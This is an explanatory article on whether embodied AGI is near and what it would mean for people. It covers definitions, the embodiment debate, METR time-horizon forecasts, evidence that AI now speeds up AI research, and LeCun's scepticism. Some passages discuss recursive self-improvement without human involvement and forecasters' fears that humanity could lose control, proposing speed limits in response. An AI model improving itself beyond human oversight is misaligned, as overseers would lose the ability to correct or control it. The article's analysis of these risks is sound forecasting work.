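# Embodied Artificial General Intelligence: Whether It Is Near and Whether It Would Endanger People

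## What AGI and embodiment mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people at most tasks. Programs have beaten people at single tasks such as chess for decades, but an AGI would also take on unfamiliar tasks much as a capable person does. An embodied AGI would control a robot and work competently in places it had never been. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and others are building humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people.

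Computer scientists disagree about how soon AGI could arrive and how capable it would be. People also disagree about what such a system would do to humans if it had a body. These questions are often confused, though answering one settles little about the other. A general system could run only on servers and never control a robot, while a factory robot with almost no intelligence can already injure a worker who steps into its path. Someone can consistently believe that AGI is five years away and that robots will stay clumsy for thirty, or that AGI is a fantasy and household robots are dangerous.

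The disputes overlap on the definition of AGI. If a system has to do physical work to count as AGI, then AGI cannot arrive before capable robots do. Otherwise, it could arrive long before any machine can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Definitions of AGI, with and without a body

Whether AGI requires a body has been unclear since the term was first used. Mark Gubrud introduced it in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Those operations involve a good deal of physical work, so his definition seems at least to imply a body. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel then popularised the term for a machine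 that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which doesn't require a robot.

The best-known framework from Google DeepMind, where Legg now works, keeps his emphasis. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In the paper's view, physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. The paper notes that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities, and that a system may need a body to learn some of what it must know about the world.

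By 2026 the same lab had partly restored physical abilities to its account of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition. One faculty, generation, covers every kind of output, including motor control of "a body or robotic actuators". They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature but don't treat them in detail, because their importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear. How much motor control would count depends on scoring, which the framework leaves open. If evaluators averaged the tasks within each faculty, a system that moved badly might still pass by writing very well.

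*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more firmly, as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It scores AI systems out of 100% using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The test excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure mental ability, not the quality of sensors and motors. Its closest item to a physical task is a picture puzzle about which way to pull the zip on a suitcase.

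The underlying theory does not require that exclusion. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities that the psychologist Kevin McGrew compiled for the theory, four of which are tactile, kinesthetic, psychomotor and psychomotor speed. McGrew is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, as is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2022 had proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus can support both that test and the group's definition without contradiction, since a group definition is a compromise, but the difference shows that even specialists do not consistently separate mental abilities from physical ones.

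Other definitions are based on jobs. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This does not exclude physical work, and plenty of valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But the closure came three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters meant. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less weight on AGI.

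The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, explicitly excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This definition excludes plumbing but includes an architect's job, except for physical tasks such as climbing around a building site. The institute's experts give 2050 as their median year for AGI in this sense, so their forecast does not cover robots.

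AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, uses the broadest definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the wording shown to respondents: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked them to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. "Every task" includes roofing and nursing. AI Impacts also asks separately about full automation of labour, which it defines as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

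Some people propose a test for AGI instead of defining it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee, which means finding the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and pressing the right buttons. In two demonstrations, robots came close to parts of this test, but neither began by entering an unfamiliar home. In January 2024, the robot company Figure AI showed a humanoid using a Keurig coffee machine after learning from videos. In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported a robotic arm that made coffee while adapting to changes around it.

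The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions on general AI, each of which combines several tests. The weaker question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a Turing test (passing as human in conversation) and three narrow tasks, all done on a computer. The stronger question, which Manifold copied for its market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single unified software system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it. It also includes a robotic assembly task, so software that could do everything except handle parts would not qualify.

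| Definition or test | What a system must do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear; the wording has no exclusion |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Reach the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No, though it adds to generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities | No |
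| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation | No |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Pass a Turing test and three narrow tasks | No |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Pass a harder Turing test and further tasks | Yes, a robotic assembly task |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Yes |

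Whether a system counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. Software that outdid every lawyer, programmer and accountant at a reasonable price could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and still fall far short of HLMI. Definitions that ignore the body can also disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a test requiring parity across a whole profile of abilities excludes systems that a looser standard might admit, because current profiles are so uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of the confusion by using a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rates AI on nine separate scales, including manipulation and robotic intelligence, instead of using a single threshold.

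Most definitions of AGI that researchers use today leave out physical work, so a claim that AGI is near is usually about software. Extending that claim to robots requires a further argument.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

An older view holds that this separation is a mistake, and that nothing could become generally intelligent without a body. From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on know-how. A person crosses a crowded room by relying on what the body has learned, without consulting rules, and the person's needs and habits determine what matters. Dreyfus concluded that programs made of explicit rules would never capture this.

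The roboticist Rodney Brooks came to a related view by building robots. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he proposed starting with simple but complete robots and adding abilities in layers. The lowest layer of one robot kept it from hitting objects, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensing directly to action, without a central model of the world. Brooks also argued that movement and perception took most of evolutionary time to develop, while language and expert knowledge arrived very late. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the rest is in place.

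Large language models, which learn mainly from text, have not followed that order. They learned to write essays and do mathematics before any machine could reliably clear a table, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. This counts against Brooks's sequence, at least as a rule for machines. It counts less against Dreyfus, because he mainly criticized hand-written rules and these models learn from examples. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a body can also reply that the models depend on bodily experience indirectly, since people with bodies wrote the text.

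The main question in the modern version is whether borrowed experience is enough. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that it isn't. They describe a sentence as one interpretation of reality that leaves out most of the conditions. For example, whether someone can eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether it is wax, whether the meal has started and how ripe it is. Judgements of ripeness ultimately rest on people having eaten bananas of that shade. Planning has the same problem, since a planner cannot choose a feasible route without knowing the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear.

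They also raise the obvious objection to their own position, which is that one could define AGI as high-level learning, planning and reasoning, and leave obstacle avoidance and motor control to robotics. They answer that the same move would let one strip out vision and language too, until only abstract planning remained, and that early AI research went wrong by abstracting in this way. The warning is fair, but it shows only that people have to draw the line somewhere, not that motor control must count as part of AGI.

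Tan and Jaiswal's other argument is that, with no agreed test for AGI, most discerning researchers will not call a system AGI until it has run a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. They may well be right about what would persuade researchers, but a system could have an ability for years before anyone found the demonstration convincing.

The opposing view is that cognition can be general without a body. A person who becomes paralysed, for example, does not stop being intelligent. But that person learned with a working body, so the example leaves open whether a mind needs one while it is forming, a possibility that Morris and colleagues allow for. Even then, the body might not have to be physical. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment covers sensing and acting in a *virtual* environment, so a system could in principle meet their requirement inside a simulator.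 On present evidence, a great deal of general ability can come from text and images alone, and nobody has shown what the limit is.

### Embodied AI and the kinds of robot

Embodied AI is a broader category than embodied AGI, and it already exists. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use the term for systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn by perceiving and acting in it. They place these systems in the overlap between classical robots and AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some independence. An industrial arm falls outside the overlap because it lacks autonomy and reasoning, as does a chatbot, which has some reasoning ability but no body. Self-driving cars and delivery robots can fall within it, so embodied AI does not need legs or a face. They add that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing label meant to set recent products apart from traditional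 robotics.

Four kinds of machine could move the same box. A fixed industrial arm follows a programmed path and may repeat it even if the box is missing. A remote-controlled humanoid can look far more impressive, but the intelligence on display belongs to the person controlling it. A scripted humanoid performs a routine that engineers prepared. Its software may do something difficult, such as keeping the machine balanced, without making any choices, and the robot would miss the box if someone slid it half a metre away. A humanoid directed by a general model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put that by the door", then works out the steps and movements itself. Only this last humanoid clearly belongs in the overlap that Perlo and colleagues describe.

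Viewers can rarely tell from a short video which of these they are seeing, and real products mix them, as when a human operator takes over from a stuck robot. The distinction matters for both disputes. Footage of a humanoid folding shirts is evidence about AI only if AI was choosing the movements, and the number of robots in use is little guide to how many can make decisions.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly single-purpose units that repeat one job, such as spraying cars. Manufacturers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000. The more versatile AI-driven machines, whether carts, arms or humanoids, "remain glitchy". In their example, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes daily.

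Researchers have not agreed that any system is an embodied AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliability was not enough. An embodied AGI would have to handle a similar range of tasks reliably and also control a body dependably in unfamiliar places.

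## The case that AGI is near

People who think AGI is near point out that test scores have risen very quickly and that AI companies' own models now do a growing share of the companies' research. The second trend matters more to the argument because building AI is mostly cognitive work, so a system that could do all of it might keep improving well past human level.

### Who expects AGI soon

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation builds the next on its own (quoted on Lockwood's website). By September he thought the process had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave no date for AGI, but he argued that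 a slowdown would be worthwhile if it provided even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which suggests that he expected those levels fairly soon.

In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further, describing AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people. Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

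In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted on a livestream that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The more advanced researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

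In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that early results on reasoning models persuaded him in 2023 that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. He expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, with jumps in the next few years at least as large as those of the past three.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland reach similar conclusions from outside the companies. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI automates programming, then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He reduced his estimate to between 5 and 20 years but said he had little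 confidence in it.

In September 2026, Hinton, Pachocki, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others published a joint paper on the pace of AI. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that the paper, which has more than twenty authors, cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark had made a bolder forecast in May, when The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

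Several of these people sell AI, and claims that it will be enormously powerful can attract investors as well as regulators. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he doubted Anthropic was sincere when it earlier called for a way to slow AI. This suspicion is reasonable, but it applies less to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and to Kokotajlo, whose organisation doesn't sell models. Where people do have a motive to exaggerate, that is mostly a reason to want measurements that the companies don't control.

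### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some executives think AGI has already arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "spiritual concept". Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

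The most striking evidence for these claims came from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI agent into a simple game it has never seen, without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

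Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness removes the model's internal reasoning after each move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The second harness let Astra keep that reasoning. The 62.7% score, from the standard harness, is therefore the one to compare with earlier models. The higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software, since human players also remember their reasoning between moves.

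With the second harness, Astra also took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the model a "meaningful step change". But ARC Prize would not treat the result as proof of AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is much more open-ended.

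Other results support that refusal, at least by the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Neither score compares Astra directly with workers, so they can't settle whether it meets the standard, but they make it hard to argue that Astra outperforms people at most work. According to Diario TI, Gary Marcus judged that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

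Scores in mathematics have also risen steeply. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, maintains a benchmark called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best models.

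The two sets of problems differ because Epoch had found errors affecting 42% of problems across FrontierMath. A correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so early scores were probably a little too low. But the errors explain very little of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same error rate and every faulty problem was impossible to pass, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

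Results like these show that a difficult test can go from almost impossible for AI to nearly solved in about a year, but they are weaker evidence of progress on work with no answer key.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of AGI start from a measure that covers longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. Models complete most of the short tasks but fail more often on longer ones, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

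In a simple form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave it alone for two working days. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes.

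| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The values for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, a small change compared with the overall rise. Values rose from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, which is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

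The estimated doubling time depends on which models researchers include. METR's January analysis gave 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months, using the stricter 80% horizon, and Anthropic and AI Futures also estimated about four months. The shorter estimates use fewer models, so one unusually good release can shift them a lot, while the longer ones include early systems that developers trained very differently.

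Fast forecasts have already been wrong once on this measure. Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that reasonably compelling arguments had pointed to very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than four hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not dramatically so. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than the fast forecast.

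METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in spring 2026. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When the model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and a small change in how METR fits the curve can shift it by many hours. "At least 16 hours" therefore means roughly that the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

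In November METR tried to extend it by releasing an update with harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and that some are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

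Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The time-horizon trend is good evidence that AI is getting better at checkable work, but anyone who uses it to predict AGI also has to assume that AI's judgement will improve too.

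### An extrapolation

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate. It would reach a working month (about 167 hours) after 3.4 doublings and a working year (2,000 hours) after about seven.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
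| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

All three doubling times come from reputable analyses of much the same data, but the dates they imply for a year-long horizon span more than two years. The starting point matters less, because if the true horizon in March was 32 hours, each date moves earlier by only one doubling time.

Requiring higher reliability makes the dates later. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so AI reaches a given task length at 80% success two doublings after reaching it at 50%. It would then reach 80% success on year-long tasks between May 2028 and January 2031. With the four-month doubling time, it would reach 80% success on three months of work in about July 2028. That is close to the date in the paper by Hinton, Bengio and the others, though they may have derived theirs differently.

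Even the slowest row gives a date far earlier than 2050, the median year for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The gap is partly due to different definitions. A model that can finish a year-long software project half the time is not yet better than a top professional in every non-physical job. But it might do enough AI research to speed up the development of one that is, which is why so many forecasters pay most attention to how well AI can do AI research.

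### Recursive self-improvement and how capable AGI would be

Most definitions of AGI require a system only to match people or to outdo good professionals, but Amodei expects something much stronger. Quartz describes his image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinate perfectly and work at machine speed. Having so many systems would need no further breakthrough once one could do the job, because a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

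The idea that AI would go on to become more intelligent, as well as more numerous, is much older. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

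A machine that designs better than people will produce better machines than people would have, but each improvement might also be harder to find than the last. The argument for an explosion doesn't show which effect would be stronger. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, and each later generation takes 70% as long as the one before. Five generations would take about 33 months instead of 60, and the total would never exceed 40 months, however many generations followed. If each generation took 95% as long, the limit would be twenty years. If each took longer than the last, progress would slow down even though AI was speeding up its own development. No real process could produce endless generations in 40 months, since chips and power stations take time to build, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on the ratio between one generation's development time and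 the next, which nobody has measured well.

In the modern version of the argument, AI helps a little with research, which produces better AI that helps more, so the process can start without an ultraintelligent machine. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark argues that AI may soon be able to design, build and train more capable systems on its own. Scientific American quotes Anthropic's caution that "We are not there yet".

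In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which makes the estimate less reliable. The figure also doesn't account for how much each piece of work matters. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the research, the effect on progress could be slight.

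Other evidence from the same period was less dramatic. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and others had likewise judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough".

METR's later findings moved the estimate up. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's work considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

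METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also gives the earlier estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card as at least 1.5 times, so Anthropic had already reported a smaller acceleration in September.

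There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the figure of 1.9. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

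METR also found that people were still running the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would speed up by less than that. If half the time needed to develop a model went on work that AI made twelve times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, stayed the same, the whole process would be only about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

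OpenAI's agents are likewise very active but still rely on people. By mid-August 2026 they were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

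Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks data like this undermines the fast forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend and the *AI 2027* scenario with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam finds that the tasks AI can complete at these companies are much shorter than the charts predict. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messy.

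His finding is compatible with METR's, since scores can rise twice as fast while messy work improves slowly. But it is a serious problem for the forecasts, because recursive self-improvement depends on real research. AI Futures could reply that AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks well, before it could manage any long project alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

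Forecasters have drawn alarming conclusions from METR's work. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) disagrees with AI Futures about 2027. He thinks the chance of AI fully automating AI research that year is under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028.

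A doubled pace, measured over about a year at one company, is strong evidence that AI now helps to build AI. It is weaker evidence of an explosion, which would require the speed-up to keep growing. Naam's comparison could help tell the two apart, because a real feedback loop should eventually lengthen the tasks that AI completes in everyday research. But Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison there.

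## The case that AGI is far off

People who doubt that AGI is near make two claims. The first is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach general intelligence, no matter how large they become. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus hold versions of this view. The second is that AGI will take a long time by any route, because so much remains to be built and made reliable. Rodney Brooks holds this view, as did Andrej Karpathy in 2025.

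Even if LLMs are a dead end, AGI isn't necessarily far off, because a different method could succeed in five years, and today's models might help researchers find it. AGI could also still take decades if LLMs are the right starting point.

### Language models and the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, but he is far more sceptical of LLMs than either of them. In 2025 he said that making LLMs bigger would not produce human-level AI, because they predict text without truly understanding the world (Fortune, 2025). He left Meta that November and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative.

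His view hasn't softened since. At Brown in spring 2026, he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports a later talk in which he granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but said they were essentially useless on real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He gave this as the reason there are still no domestic robots.

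LeCun starts from the premise that little of the world gets into text. He often compares an LLM with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes by eye, about as much as a large model's training text. The child can't write an essay but knows that cups fall and that a ball behind the sofa still exists. The comparison is suggestive, but much of what a child sees is repetition, and people born blind also learn that cups fall.

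AMI Labs is working on world models, systems that predict what the world will be like after an action. Predicting every pixel would be hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description instead. An encoder E turns an image or video clip x into a list of numbers, s = E(x). A predictor P takes that description and a possible action a, and estimates the description of what comes next:

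ŝ′ = P(s, a)

Training compares ŝ′ with E(x′), the description of what actually came next, and adjusts the networks to shrink the difference. The encoder can therefore learn to omit the leaves from its descriptions and keep the oncoming car. It could also learn to give every scene the same description, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to build in something that prevents this.

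To plan, the system encodes a goal, such as a picture of a cup on a shelf. It then uses the predictor to simulate many sequences of actions and picks the one whose final description is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, a video version from June 2025, as a technical example of the approach. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar labs, such as picking up an object and putting it down. That is impressive for so little robot data, but these tasks are much simpler than tidying a kitchen.

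Investors put $1.03 billion into LeCun's AMI Labs in March 2026, so he stands to gain financially if LLMs fail, as Amodei does if they succeed. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat frontier LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

One of LeCun's technical arguments has not held up. He used to stress that because LLMs write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, their errors should accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off track, an answer of n tokens stays on track with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than 0.01% for ten thousand. Yet models now write far longer chains of reasoning and still reach correct answers to research-level mathematics problems. The formula fails because models can recover from many errors, for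 example by detecting a wrong step and going back.

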